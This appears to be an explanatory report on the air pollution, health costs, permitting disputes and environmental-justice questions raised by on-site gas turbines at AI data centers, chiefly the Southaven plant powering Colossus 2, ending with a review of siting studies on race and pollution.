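# Environmental justice and local legitimacy in the siting of frontier AI data centers

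## Why AI developers build their own gas power plants

Frontier AI data centers are very large computing sites where companies train and run the most capable AI models. In the United States, their developers increasingly rely on on-site generation, which means making electricity at or next to the data center for its own use, usually by burning natural gas, instead of buying it from the grid. Exhaust from these plants drifts over nearby neighborhoods. Residents, civil rights groups and environmental lawyers have fought the plants in the name of environmental justice, the demand that environmental burdens fall fairly and that the people who bear them have a real say. Much of that fight has centered on a plant in Southaven, Mississippi, which powers a data center called Colossus 2 just across the state line in Memphis, Tennessee.

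### The wait for the grid

AI data centers contain racks of servers built around graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. The servers train models by feeding them enormous datasets, often for weeks or months, and run the finished models to answer users, which is called inference. Training keeps the chips busy almost constantly, so a site needs a lot of electricity day and night.

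Most data centers built before the AI boom draw 1 to 2 megawatts (MW, a million watts) or less, while new requests for grid connections generally exceed 100 MW and can approach 1 gigawatt (GW, a thousand megawatts), according to *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026). Colossus 2 held roughly 770,000 GPUs in July 2026 and needed nearly 1 GW, according to *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026). A gigawatt would serve very roughly 800,000 homes.

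US data centers used an estimated 192 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 4.7 percent of national consumption, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). The report projects that this share will reach 11.8 percent in 2030, with a range from 9.5 to 15.3 percent. In its central estimate, data centers account for a third of all growth in US electricity use between 2024 and 2030. The forecast is based on the chips that companies plan to buy and does not model shortages of grid power, so it describes demand more than what utilities can deliver.

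AI developers build their own gas power plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Many regional grids cannot supply a large data center without extensive upgrades, and connecting one can take years (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*). A Power 107 news report, *Surge in gas-fired power for data centers, with Texas leading*, put the typical wait at seven years.

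Delays are expensive for AI developers. Cleanview, an energy-data firm, estimates that AI data centers can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. At that rate, a 1 GW site that opens a year late forgoes $10 billion to $12 billion in revenue. A gas plant of the same size and the simplest design costs about $1.4 billion to build, based on the price per kilowatt used in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Martos, 2026). Revenue is not profit, and the chips cost far more than the turbines, but the difference helps explain why a developer would accept an inefficient power plant in order to open sooner. Federal policy also encourages developers to supply their own power. In March 2026 the White House introduced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary pledge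 for AI companies to "build, bring, or buy" their own power so that other customers don't bear the cost.

Martos's figures come from Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks energy projects worldwide. In August 2026 it counted 378 GW of gas-fired capacity in development in the United States, of which 189 GW would directly power data centers. The data center portion had nearly doubled in six months, but only 16.9 GW of it, about 9 percent, was under construction. More than half of the data center projects had no named manufacturer for their turbines or engines. Martos concedes that it is nearly impossible to tell which proposals have a real chance. The 189 GW is best read as a measure of what developers intend to build. Equipment orders are firmer evidence. Buyers ordered 51 GW of gas turbines in 2025, the most since 2000, according to S&P Global's *Data center loads drive gas turbine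 orders to highest level since 2000* (2026).

### Turbines, engines and backup generators

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and uses the hot, expanding mixture to spin a shaft that drives a generator. In a simple-cycle plant, the hot exhaust then goes up the stack. A combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust heat to make steam that drives a second turbine, so it generates about 1.5 times as much electricity from the same amount of gas, but it takes longer to build.

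Large turbines also have multi-year lead times, according to the three leading manufacturers, so developers have turned to smaller machines that factories can deliver faster. Some are aeroderivative turbines, which are adapted from aircraft engines, and others are reciprocating engines, which use pistons, as truck engines do. Reciprocating engines made up 45 GW of the data center proposals in Global Energy Monitor's August count, more than three times the figure six months earlier. Together with simple-cycle turbines, they make up nearly half of the generating technology in data center proposals, compared with 17 percent in gas projects unrelated to data centers. The pressure to open quickly thus pushes developers toward equipment that emits more per unit of electricity.

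The quickest option is to haul in a turbine on a trailer and connect it to a gas line and a transformer. The trailer-mounted units at Southaven can each generate about 16 to 30 MW, so a gigawatt takes dozens of them.

Nearly every data center also keeps diesel generators, sometimes a great many, which normally run only during outages and tests. Harress (2026) reported in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* that in November 2026 Mississippi was considering a permit for 50 diesel engines of 3 MW each at a data center in Rankin County, in the center of the state. The draft permit would allow each engine to run 100 hours a year for maintenance and unlimited hours in an emergency.

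### What the exhaust contains and how to clean it

Nitrogen oxides (NOx), the pollutant at the center of most disputes over gas turbines, form when the heat of a flame makes nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine. Diesel is worse for NOx. By the emission factors that Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid compiled, an uncontrolled diesel engine emits more than three times as much per unit of fuel energy as an uncontrolled coal boiler.

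Nitrogen dioxide is the NOx gas that regulators limit in outdoor air and satellites can detect. It irritates the lungs and aggravates asthma.

Ground-level ozone, the main ingredient of smog, forms when NOx reacts with organic vapors in sunlight. It builds up on hot days and inflames the airways.

Fine particles, or PM2.5, are less than 2.5 microns across, small enough to travel deep into the lungs. Turbines emit some directly. More form downwind over several hours as NOx from the turbines turns into nitrate, so part of the harm falls far from the plant.

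Formaldehyde is a gas left over from incomplete combustion. It causes cancer in people after long exposure.

Operators can remove most of the NOx with selective catalytic reduction (SCR). They spray ammonia into the exhaust and pass the mixture over a catalyst, where the ammonia and NOx react to form nitrogen and water. Qiang and colleagues assume that SCR added to an existing turbine removes 90 percent of the NOx. A little ammonia escapes unreacted, and strict permits cap the amount. Operators often install an oxidation catalyst alongside SCR to reduce carbon monoxide and organic gases. A cheaper way to reduce NOx is to inject purified water into the flame. The water cools the flame so that less NOx forms, but far more remains than with SCR. SCR and water injection both work on trailer-mounted turbines, and the Southaven fleet includes turbines with each.

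### Who decides what

Federal, state and sometimes county agencies share the decision on whether a gas plant may run beside a neighborhood. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for pollutants in outdoor air and emission standards for new turbines, and it approves each state's plan for carrying out the Clean Air Act. State agencies issue most of the permits. In Mississippi, the Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) and a separate Permit Board handle permitting, and the Board issued the permit for Southaven's permanent plant. County agencies sometimes issue permits instead, as the Shelby County Health Department does in Memphis.

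Zoning boards and city councils control land use, so they can keep a power plant away from houses, but they do not set its emission limits. William Jerome, an alderman in Southaven, now advises other cities to check their zoning before they invite a data center. The electric utility decides when a large customer may connect to the grid. Around Memphis and Southaven, the bulk electricity supplier is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation.

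An air permit depends on where the smokestack stands, regardless of who uses the electricity. Colossus 2's computers are in Tennessee but its stacks are in Mississippi, so health officials in Memphis could not grant or refuse the plant a permit, although its plume crosses into their county.

### Memphis and Southaven

xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which makes the chatbot Grok, built Colossus 1 in a former Electrolux plant in South Memphis. Musk has said that xAI looked for an empty factory because it learned a new building could take up to two years. Colossus 1 was relying on temporary gas turbines by 2024 and now has more than 220,000 GPUs. Early in 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15 permanent turbines. Four months later, the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit legal group, flew over the site and counted 35 turbines operating. The center threatened to sue, and the county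 health department then approved the 15 permanent ones. The temporary turbines disappeared from Memphis at about the time similar ones began to appear in Southaven.

Colossus 2 is in Whitehaven, a neighborhood at the southern edge of Memphis, and its main power plant is about 1.5 km away in Southaven. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in 2026 and made it part of a division called SpaceXAI. A subsidiary, MZX Tech, owns the power plant site. SpaceXAI trains Grok at Colossus 2 and also rents out computing power. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs across the two Colossus sites, under a deal that could run through May 2029.

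On July 29, 2025, MDEQ told the company by letter that trailer-mounted turbines staying no more than twelve months needed no air permit, a position that a federal judge rejected in October 2026. The first three turbines arrived three days after the letter. For a long time, it was unclear to the public how many more arrived and when. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), which the state and MZX Tech concluded on July 30, lists every turbine with its arrival date and pollution controls. The following history is based on totals from that list.

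| Date | Turbines on site | With SCR | Capacity (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 29, 2025 | 18 | 7 | 405 |
| January 6, 2026 | 27 | 14 | 576 |
| April 14, 2026 | 37 | 14 | 876 |
| June 10, 2026 | 60 | 14 | 1,506 |
| July 15, 2026 | 69 | 14 | 1,776 |

The April date is when the NAACP, the national civil rights organization, sued xAI. *NAACP sues Musk's xAI over data center pollution* (Marshall, 2026) reported that the complaint cited 27 turbines. That number was correct in January, but the roster lists 37 by the day of filing. In mid-July, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) based its count of 59 on regulators' emails. The roster lists 60 for June 10.

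All 14 turbines with SCR had arrived by January, as the table's third column shows, and none of the 42 that came later had it. By July, the SCR units made up 13 percent of the fleet's capacity. The roster records when turbines arrived, not how hard they ran. Gauld and colleagues, who measured the plume by satellite, concluded that only part of the fleet was operating for much of the period.

These machines were meant to run only until a permanent plant was built. On March 11, 2026, the state's Permit Board approved 41 fixed turbines at the same address, totaling around 1,200 MW. These are also simple-cycle, but each must have SCR and an oxidation catalyst. Supply problems delayed construction, and in July at least 27 of the 41 were still being built. The July order therefore let 13 of the trailers with SCR stay past their twelve months, until the end of 2026, and set a shutdown date for every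 other trailer.

At the end of August the company announced that it had shut down 11 turbines (Bennett, 2026, *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*). These first retirements were on schedule, since the roster lists 11 units due to retire that month, all without SCR. Most of the remaining units without SCR have deadlines between March and July 2027.

On November 29, 2026, Musk wrote that a new 500-kilovolt link to TVA would bring Colossus 2 almost 1 GW more power. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) noted that TVA had given no figure and that its last documented approval was for something above 100 MW. Two days after Musk's post, Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported that the site was connected. The first trailers had reached Southaven sixteen months earlier, so on-site generation saved roughly that much time.

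The gas plant may still stay open. The permanent turbines are under construction, and the operator holds rights to pipeline capacity through 2035. SpaceXAI also keeps adding computers that need power. In early November, Musk expected two more data centers in the Southaven complex, Gun Range and Spam, to open before the end of the year.

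## How much pollution the plants emit and what harm it does

Gas plants cause local, regional, and global harm. Local pollution is the exhaust that neighbors breathe within a few kilometers of the stacks, before the wind dilutes it. Regional pollution forms in the air as the exhaust travels for hours, and it reaches people hundreds of kilometers away. Climate emissions, mainly carbon dioxide, mix through the whole atmosphere, so their effect is the same wherever the plant is.

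A single plant can give nearby and distant residents different grounds for complaint because its exhaust changes as it travels. At Southaven the main local pollutant is nitrogen dioxide, and the increase around the turbines falls by half within about 4 km. The nitrate particles that form later spread so widely that about half of the deaths they cause occur more than 150 km from the site, according to Qiang and colleagues.

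### What two satellite studies found

The operator does not publish hourly emissions from the Southaven trailers, and the nearest regulatory nitrogen dioxide monitor that has operated recently is about 25 km away. Two research teams instead used satellite data from TEMPO, a NASA instrument that scans the contiguous United States every daylight hour in pixels of roughly 2 by 4.5 km. TEMPO measures the total nitrogen dioxide in the column of air above each pixel, not the concentration at street level.

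Qiang and colleagues examined whether pollution over the site had risen and whether the turbines were the cause. They paired scans taken from noon to 4 p.m. between April and July 2026 with scans from the same date and hour in 2024 and 2025. In each scan, they calculated how much more nitrogen dioxide there was within 5 km of the turbines than over a reference area 10 to 20 km away, to cancel out region-wide changes. They weighted the reference area to resemble the site in traffic, land use and earlier pollution. Over 310 paired scans, the excess near the turbines rose by an amount equal to about 49 percent of the earlier average there, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 26 to 74 percent. In August and September the increase was about 2.4 times as large.

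They then used a second satellite instrument, TROPOMI, to compare Southaven with 655 other urban locations, scoring each location's change against its own history. Southaven scored 4.63 and no other place exceeded 1.82. The highest score anywhere in the previous six years was 2.68.

Several checks tie the increase to the turbines. It grew as turbines without SCR arrived. It also extended downwind and was strongest when the wind was weak. In summer 2025, after construction began but before any turbines arrived, the same method found no increase. A TVA gas plant 1.5 km away emits only about 20 kg of NOx an hour, and its output changed little. The method also found no clear increase at a data center campus in Abilene, Texas, whose turbines have SCR. About 116,000 people live where the Southaven increase was largest. Most are Black, and two-thirds live in Tennessee.

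Gauld and colleagues instead measured the mass of NOx leaving the site each hour. They collected cloud-free TEMPO scans over two weeks, dropped those with winds below 3 meters a second, and rotated the images to align the wind direction. They then averaged the images to make a faint plume stand out from the noise. After subtracting the pattern from before the turbines arrived, they added up the nitrogen dioxide across the plume at several distances downwind and multiplied by the wind speed to get the mass passing each hour. They converted nitrogen dioxide to total NOx using a fixed ratio of 1.38.

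To check the method, they applied it to seven US power plants whose stacks have continuous monitors. The satellite estimates were too low by a factor of 1.78 on average, so they multiplied the Southaven results by that factor. They first detected a plume in December 2025, at 530 kg an hour. After February 2026 emissions averaged 870 kg an hour, plus or minus 165, and in the first half of August they reached about 1,250 kg an hour.

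The measured average was about 19 times higher (95 percent range 11 to 26) than the roughly 47 kg an hour that the permit allows for all 41 permanent turbines combined. This ratio shows how much dirtier the trailers were than the plant meant to replace them. It does not by itself show a violation, because the permit covers the permanent turbines and the trailers ran under separate rules.

### Why the two emission figures differ fourfold

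Qiang and colleagues put the fleet's emissions at 216 kg an hour from April to July, a quarter of the satellite figure from Gauld and colleagues. Their estimate comes from an engineering inventory, a calculation from equipment records, rather than from their satellite data. For each of 68 turbines, they multiplied capacity, load, operating hours, fuel use and NOx per unit of fuel. The hours came from a June 2026 log of units 1 to 60 that the operator's consultant gave the state. They extended June's pattern to the other months and assumed running turbines operated at 80 percent load. Loads of 60 to 100 percent would give 162 to 269 kg an hour.

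The different periods do not explain the gap. The satellite average covers March to mid-August, when the site held an average of 934 MW of turbines without SCR. The inventory covers April to July, when it held about 1,250 MW. The satellite estimate of NOx should therefore be lower. Per megawatt of installed capacity, the two estimates differ by a factor of about 5.5.

The inventory's figures for operating hours and fuel use look fairly solid. Pipeline records provide an independent check, since the turbines can burn only the gas delivered to them. Scheduled deliveries from mid-July to September imply 181 to 309 kg of NOx an hour, assuming the same emissions per unit of fuel.

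The inventory's weak point is its assumption that the water injection at Southaven worked as designed. Its emission factors come from manufacturers' specifications, permit documents and standard EPA tables, and the stack tests that support them come from two water-injected turbines in California. In June the units without SCR delivered about 356,000 megawatt-hours, an average of about 490 MW. To emit the satellite estimate of 870 kg of NOx an hour at that output, they would have had to release about 1.75 kg per megawatt-hour, nearly four times the inventory's figure. Either the water injection was reducing emissions very little or the satellite estimate is too high.

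The satellite estimate has weaknesses too. The seven calibration plants are in remote places with clean air around them, while Southaven is on the edge of a city and needed a different method of subtracting background pollution. The scans also cover only daylight hours. But even without the correction factor, the estimate is 489 kg an hour, more than twice the inventory.

One of the checks by Qiang and colleagues also points to a higher rate. They simulated how exhaust from the nearby TVA plant spreads and calculated that the plant would have to emit about 65 times its reported amount to produce the increase that TEMPO observed. The plant reported about 20 kg an hour, so the simulated source would be roughly 1,300 kg an hour. Different assumptions about NOx chemistry give 1,100 to 1,800 kg. These figures are rough because about three-quarters of the observed increase came during weak winds,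 when plumes are hard to simulate, and because the TVA plant does not release its exhaust in exactly the same place as the trailers. Even so, a rate of 216 kg an hour is hard to reconcile with the amount of nitrogen dioxide in the air.

The true emission rate is still uncertain, but the inventory seems more likely to be too low than too high. Stack tests on the water-injected units at Southaven would resolve most of the uncertainty, as would continued satellite monitoring of the site when those units are removed, which is planned for 2027.

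### From kilograms to deaths

At 216 kg an hour, the fleet would emit about 1,900 metric tons of NOx a year. To estimate the resulting deaths, Qiang and colleagues used InMAP, a simplified air quality model that estimates how emissions in one place change fine particle levels elsewhere. They combined those changes with local population and death rates, assuming that an adult's risk of death rises 6 percent for every extra 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter of air. They estimated about 4.4 premature deaths a year. Valuing each death at $11.3 million, the figure the EPA has used, gives an annual cost of $49 million.

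The damage is therefore about $26,000 per metric ton of NOx, or one death for every 430 tons. In the model, deaths rise in proportion to emissions, so the table uses these ratios to convert the satellite rate and the permanent plant's annual limit. Only the inventory row is a published estimate. The other two are illustrations that assume the exhaust rises and spreads as it does from the trailers.

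| Case | NOx (kg an hour) | NOx (metric tons a year) | Deaths a year | Damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent plant at its annual limit | 42 | 360 | 0.8 | $9 million |
| Trailer fleet, engineering inventory | 216 | 1,900 | 4.4 | $49 million |
| Trailer fleet, satellite rate | 870 | 7,600 | 18 | $198 million |

These are annual rates, not counts of deaths so far, because the fleet grew through the spring and its units are due to be removed in stages.

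The health estimate is about as uncertain as the emissions. With the same inventory, a second air quality model, AP4, gives 6.0 deaths, and a third, EASIUR, gives 1.5. Replacing the 6 percent risk with the 12 percent found in a newer study of US adults raises the InMAP figure to 8.5. Combining that higher risk with the satellite emission rate would give about 34 deaths a year. A fair range for the fleet at its 2026 size is from one or two deaths a year to more than thirty.

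Most of those deaths would occur outside Mississippi, the state that authorized the turbines. InMAP estimates that 18 percent would occur in Mississippi, 35 percent in Tennessee and 47 percent farther away, while AP4 estimates that only about 3 percent would occur in Mississippi.

Climate damage is larger in dollars. If the fleet burned fuel all year at the rate the team estimates for June, it would emit roughly 2.8 to 3.7 million metric tons of carbon dioxide, based on the carbon content of natural gas in tables compiled by Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid. At $190 a ton, the value the Biden administration's EPA published in 2023, the damage would be $530 million to $710 million a year. At an earlier federal value of about $50 a ton, it would be $140 million to $190 million, still well above the $49 million. Much of this damage would have happened even if the power had come from the grid, because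 generating grid power also emits carbon dioxide.

### How the turbines compare with the grid

If Colossus 2 had drawn its power from the grid, other plants would have burned more fuel. The emissions from that extra fuel, called marginal emissions, can differ a lot from the grid's average because nuclear plants and wind farms usually run at full output and cannot respond to new demand. Qiang and colleagues used an EPA tool to simulate which plants in the Tennessee region would respond.

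In their inventory, turbines without SCR emit about 0.46 kg of NOx per megawatt-hour, compared with 0.18 kg from the marginal grid plants and 0.04 kg from turbines with SCR. NOx from the whole fleet does about $10 of health damage per megawatt-hour, 3.6 times as much as NOx from the grid. Including sulfur dioxide and directly emitted particles raises the grid's damage to about $16 per megawatt-hour and the fleet's to between $15 and $16.50, so the two are about equal. Coal plants cause most of the grid's damage. They supply only about 28 percent of the marginal power but cause nearly all of its sulfur dioxide damage.

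That tie depends on the inventory's emission rate. If the satellite rate is right, the fleet's damage would be about $42 per megawatt-hour, between two and three times the grid's. The result also depends on the model. With exhaust released at ground level, InMAP puts the fleet's damage 31 to 44 percent above the grid's even at the inventory rate, while AP4 puts it about a third below.

With SCR on every unit, the fleet would do less damage than the grid in every model tested. In the main model, it would do roughly half as much, even counting the small ammonia emissions that the permanent plant's permit allows. On-site gas power can therefore be cleaner than the grid power it replaces. Units without SCR produced 78 percent of the fleet's electricity and 98 percent of its NOx, and retrofitting them would prevent about 88 percent of the deaths. Whether that justifies the cost depends on how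 many years of use are counted, which became part of the dispute over temporary turbines.

Even where on-site turbines and marginal grid power cause the same number of total deaths, they harm different people. The pollution from marginal grid power comes from many plants across the region, while on-site turbines concentrate their nitrogen dioxide in one set of neighborhoods. A comparison of total deaths does not account for this difference.

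### National estimates

Two studies have estimated the damage from all US data centers, with similar headline figures that count different things. *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller 2026) put the total for 2025 at $24.6 billion, about 80 percent of it from greenhouse gases. Muller estimated the electricity use of about 2,800 operating data centers and multiplied each one's use by the average emissions rate of the power plants in its region. He then used AP4 to value the deaths from air pollution and applied $190 a ton to the carbon dioxide. In his sensitivity tests, the total ranged from about $10 billion with a lower carbon price to about $33 billion with data centers running harder.

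That leaves about $5 billion for air pollution, or very roughly 500 premature deaths a year at the $10 million he assigns to each. The $5 billion works out to about $20 per megawatt-hour, close to the $16 that Qiang's team found for grid power around Memphis with a different method.

Han, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Health-Informed Computing*, projected that if data centers grow quickly, their health costs will exceed $20 billion in 2028, with about 1,300 deaths and 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms. The comparable figure from Muller is his $5 billion in health damage, not his $24.6 billion. Growth accounts for much of the difference. Data centers used 5 to 6 percent of US electricity in Muller's estimate for 2025, and high-growth forecasts for 2028 put the share at about 12 percent. Doubling Muller's estimate of deaths gives about 1,000, close to the projected 1,300. Most of the remaining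 gap in dollars probably comes from the value each study assigns to a death and from illness, which Muller leaves out to avoid double counting.

Muller's use of average emissions is open to question. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid argue that marginal emissions are the better measure for new demand, and Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Air quality and health impacts of Data Center electricity demand*, make the related point that such large, constant loads change which power plants run. Muller's electricity total may also be too high. He estimates about 250 terawatt-hours for 2025, while Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated 192 for 2024.

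For on-site plants, the larger problem is that his method treats every data center as a grid customer. It assigns a data center that runs on its own turbines its region's average emissions, regardless of what the turbines emit. The American Lung Association's *SOTA 2026 Data Center Factsheet* (2026) notes that most of the industry's smog and particle pollution is emitted away from data center sites. That off-site share will fall if developers build even a modest part of the gas capacity they have proposed. According to the inventory, each gigawatt of turbines without SCR at Southaven causes about 3.4 deaths a year. A ton of the same emissions from other on-site plants, in Texas, Ohio and Memphis, would do 55 to 93 percent as much harm.

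### Diesel backup

Based on Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid's emission factor, uncontrolled diesel engines emit about 15 kg of NOx per megawatt-hour, more than thirty times the rate of the Southaven units without SCR. But on-site turbines operate around the clock, according to EESI's *Data centers are hotbeds of health risks*, while backup generators rarely run. The 50 diesel engines proposed for Rankin County, Mississippi, would emit at most about 230 metric tons of NOx a year, about an eighth of the Southaven inventory, if each ran its full 100 maintenance hours at the uncontrolled rate. New engines usually emit less than this rate, but a long blackout could push the total much higher.

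Clusters of data centers are a greater concern than single sites. Eslami (2025), in *Air Quality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Assessment of Data Centers in Texas*, explains that Texas regulators usually treat backup generators as emergency equipment and do not require detailed modeling of how their exhaust spreads. Each site can pass review on its own while dozens of sites test engines in the same district, sometimes on hot summer days when ozone forms most easily. His tonnages are less reliable. He estimates that a 2.5 MW generator emits more than 5 metric tons of NOx per 100 hours, whereas the factor above gives about 3.8.

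One widely discussed estimate put the health cost of diesel backup in Northern Virginia at $220 million to $300 million a year. The blogger Andy Masley, in *A crash course on US air pollution*, finds that hard to believe because it equals about a fifth of the $1.2 billion in annual tax revenue that the two biggest data center counties there collect, though he accepts that local air pollution from data centers is a real problem. A rough check supports some of his doubt. At Southaven's damage per ton, $220 million in harm would take about 8,500 tons of NOx. To emit that much, 5.6 GW of uncontrolled diesel engines would have to run at full load for 100 hours, which is a lot for backup equipment. However, more people live downwind of Northern Virginia than of Southaven, which would raise the damage per ton. The estimate also depends heavily on how many hours the modelers assumed the engines run.

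### What the estimates leave out

The figure of 4.4 deaths includes only those caused by nitrate particles that form from NOx. It leaves out at least four other harms, two of which can be roughly estimated from other numbers in Qiang and colleagues' study.

Directly emitted particles and sulfur dioxide increase the fleet's damage per megawatt-hour by half to two-thirds. Including them would raise the $49 million estimate to between $75 million and $80 million. Ozone would add about a fifth of the $49 million, judging by how much it raises the estimated benefits of SCR.

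The effect on childhood asthma is harder to estimate. Researchers have linked nitrogen dioxide to new cases, and about 30,000 children live in the area where the satellite recorded the largest increase. But the satellite measures the whole column of air, which does not show how much nitrogen dioxide children breathe at ground level. There is no regulatory monitor in that area, and the nearest one in Tennessee had reported no 2026 data by May, so regulators cannot tell from their own measurements whether the air there meets the federal limit.

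Neither satellite study measured formaldehyde, and the health models do not include the cancers it may cause. Oxidation catalysts remove much of the formaldehyde, but at Southaven only the 14 turbines with SCR have them.

These omissions also affect where the harm appears to fall. The finding that 82 percent of deaths occur outside Mississippi covers only nitrate particles. Asthma from nitrogen dioxide and cancer from formaldehyde would mostly occur close to the site, so including them would shift some of the estimated harm back toward Southaven and south Memphis.

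### Noise

Residents often complain about noise before they mention air pollution because they can hear it. Bray and Dominici (2026), in *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers*, reviewed the available measurements, most of which residents, officials or journalists took with ordinary sound meters. In Southaven, the mayor's readings ranged from 39 to 70 decibels, and a class action lawsuit alleges more than 70 at residential property lines. After the company made changes, the mayor reported that it was complying with the city's requests. Residents disagreed, and a television station recorded 42 to 65 decibels. Because the readings come from different places, times and instruments, Bray and Dominici warn against comparing or pooling them.

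No peer-reviewed study of health outcomes among people exposed to data center noise was found, so the case for harm rests on other sources. Research on roads, railways and aircraft links environmental noise to annoyance and disturbed sleep, and some studies suggest that low-frequency hums are more annoying than their loudness implies. Complaints about data centers often concern a steady hum of this kind. Standard decibel readings give little weight to low frequencies, so a site can meet a city's noise limit even when its hum carries into nearby bedrooms.

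## What forty years of siting studies found about race, income and pollution

Nitrogen dioxide and noise from a gas plant mostly affect people who live nearby, so it matters how companies and governments choose the site. Since the early 1980s, researchers have looked for disproportionate siting in the United States, meaning the placement of polluting facilities in poor or minority neighborhoods more often than chance or neutral factors would explain. Most of the classic studies cover commercial hazardous waste facilities, which treat, store or bury other companies' dangerous waste for a fee, so their findings apply to power plants only by analogy.

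People often run together three claims about siting:

- Polluting facilities are more common today in poor or minority neighborhoods than elsewhere.
- Those neighborhoods were already poor or minority when the facilities arrived.
- Developers or officials chose those neighborhoods because of who lived there.

A current map can show whether facilities cluster in minority neighborhoods. Researchers need a census from about the time a facility opened to learn whether the residents were there first. Motive is the hardest to establish, because a company that only wanted cheap land could leave the same pattern on the map as one that set out to spare white neighborhoods.

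Whether a siting decision is "disproportionate" depends on whether one counts the share of people of color in a community or their number. In *Locally Undesirable Land Uses in Minority Neighborhoods* (1994), the legal scholar Vicki Been gave the example of a developer choosing between a town of 5,000 people, 12 percent of them people of color, and a town of 1,000, where the share is 20 percent. By most studies' measures, the smaller town would be the disproportionate choice because its minority share is higher. Yet a facility there would expose 200 people of color, compared with 600 in the larger town.

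### The Warren County landfill and the first counts

In 1978 a waste hauler illegally dumped 31,000 gallons of PCBs, toxic chemicals once common in electrical equipment, along North Carolina roads. The state had to bury the contaminated soil and screened more than 90 locations for a landfill. The last two candidates were in Chatham County, which was 27 percent Black, and Warren County, which was 60 percent Black. The state rated them about equally suitable. Chatham's site was public land and the county refused to sell it, so the state took the Warren site, a foreclosed private property.

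Civil rights groups joined residents in protest in 1982, and police made more than 500 arrests. The NAACP asked a federal court to stop the landfill, arguing that the siting was racially discriminatory. The court refused and wrote that the state had chosen Warren County mainly because the site was available.

Economists Banzhaf, Ma and Timmins (2018) give a different account in *Environmental Justice*. They note that the Warren site had a shallow water table and that its neighbors drank from private wells. The other site was publicly owned, which gave Chatham's residents a say in the decision. On this account, the Warren site was available partly because the township that received the landfill had no mayor or city council to refuse it on residents' behalf.

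Two members of Congress then asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, whether Warren County was typical. GAO's *Siting of Hazardous Waste Landfills* (1983) covered eight southeastern states, where four landfills took hazardous waste from elsewhere. For each landfill, GAO looked up 1980 census figures for the surrounding township or county subdivision and for neighboring areas with borders within about four miles. The table's third column combines the host area with those neighbors, using GAO's population figures.

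| Landfill | Host area, % Black | Host area and neighbors, % Black | State, % Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Waste Management, Alabama | 90 | 80 | 26 |
| SCA Services, South Carolina | 38 | 65 | 30 |
| Industrial Chemical, South Carolina | 52 | 41 | 30 |
| Warren County, North Carolina | 66 | 60 | 22 |

GAO's best-known finding was that three of the four host communities were majority Black. When neighboring areas are included, three sites are still majority Black, but the SCA Services landfill replaces one of the original three. Its host area was 38 percent Black, and the neighboring areas were 92, 74 and 69 percent Black. By either measure, the Black share of the population exceeded the state average at all four sites. The poverty rate was at least 26 percent in every host area, compared with 14 to 19 percent statewide.

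The areas around the four landfills GAO studied look less unusual when compared with their own counties. Warren County as a whole was 60 percent Black, and the SCA Services area had a lower Black share than the county around it. Much of the disparity came from which counties got the landfills. Four landfills are too few to support general conclusions, and GAO said it had not checked who lived in these places when the landfills opened.

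The United Church of Christ's *Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States* (1987), the first national study, compared ZIP code areas with and without commercial hazardous waste facilities. People of color made up 12 percent of residents, on average, in areas without a facility, 24 percent in areas with one, and 38 percent in areas with two or more or with one of the country's five largest landfills. Race predicted the location of facilities better than income or home values, even after the researchers accounted for region and urbanization.

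The report did a great deal to put the issue on the national agenda, but one of its most striking statistics is weak evidence of racial disparity. It found that three of every five Black and Hispanic Americans lived in communities with abandoned toxic waste sites, as did more than half of all Americans. As Been pointed out, the report's own figures put the share at 56 percent for people of color and 54 percent for white people. The evidence on working commercial facilities was much stronger, though the average host community was still about three-quarters white.

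### How the choice of area changes the answer

Anderton, Anderson and colleagues (1994), in *Hazardous Waste Facilities*, repeated the national comparison using smaller areas, census tracts, which usually hold 2,500 to 8,000 people, and got a different result. They found no consistent, statistically significant difference in race or ethnicity between tracts with a commercial facility and tracts without one. In related work that year, they found that manufacturing employment predicted facility locations better than race did.

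Smaller areas should give a more precise picture, so the result seemed to seriously undermine the earlier studies. But pollution crosses tract boundaries. A hypothetical map helps illustrate the problem.

A hypothetical county has 20,000 residents, 40 percent of them minority, and one waste facility. The facility is just inside the eastern edge of Tract A, a rural tract of 40 square miles with 4,000 residents, 20 percent of them minority. Across the boundary is Tract B, a dense neighborhood two miles on each side with 8,000 residents, 80 percent of them minority. The other 8,000 residents live miles away, and 10 percent of them are minority.

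In a tract-level comparison, the facility counts as part of Tract A, which is 20 percent minority. The rest of the county, including Tract B, is 45 percent minority, so the facility appears to be in an unusually white area.

A circle with a one-mile radius around the facility covers 3.14 square miles, half in each tract. Tract A has 100 people per square mile, so its half holds about 157 people, 31 of them minority. Tract B has 2,000 people per square mile, so its half holds about 3,140 people, about 2,510 of them minority. Minority residents therefore make up 77 percent of the people within a mile of the facility.

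| Method | Minority share near the facility | Minority share elsewhere in the county |
|---|---|---|
| Tract that contains the facility | 20% | 45% |
| One-mile circle | 77% | 33% |

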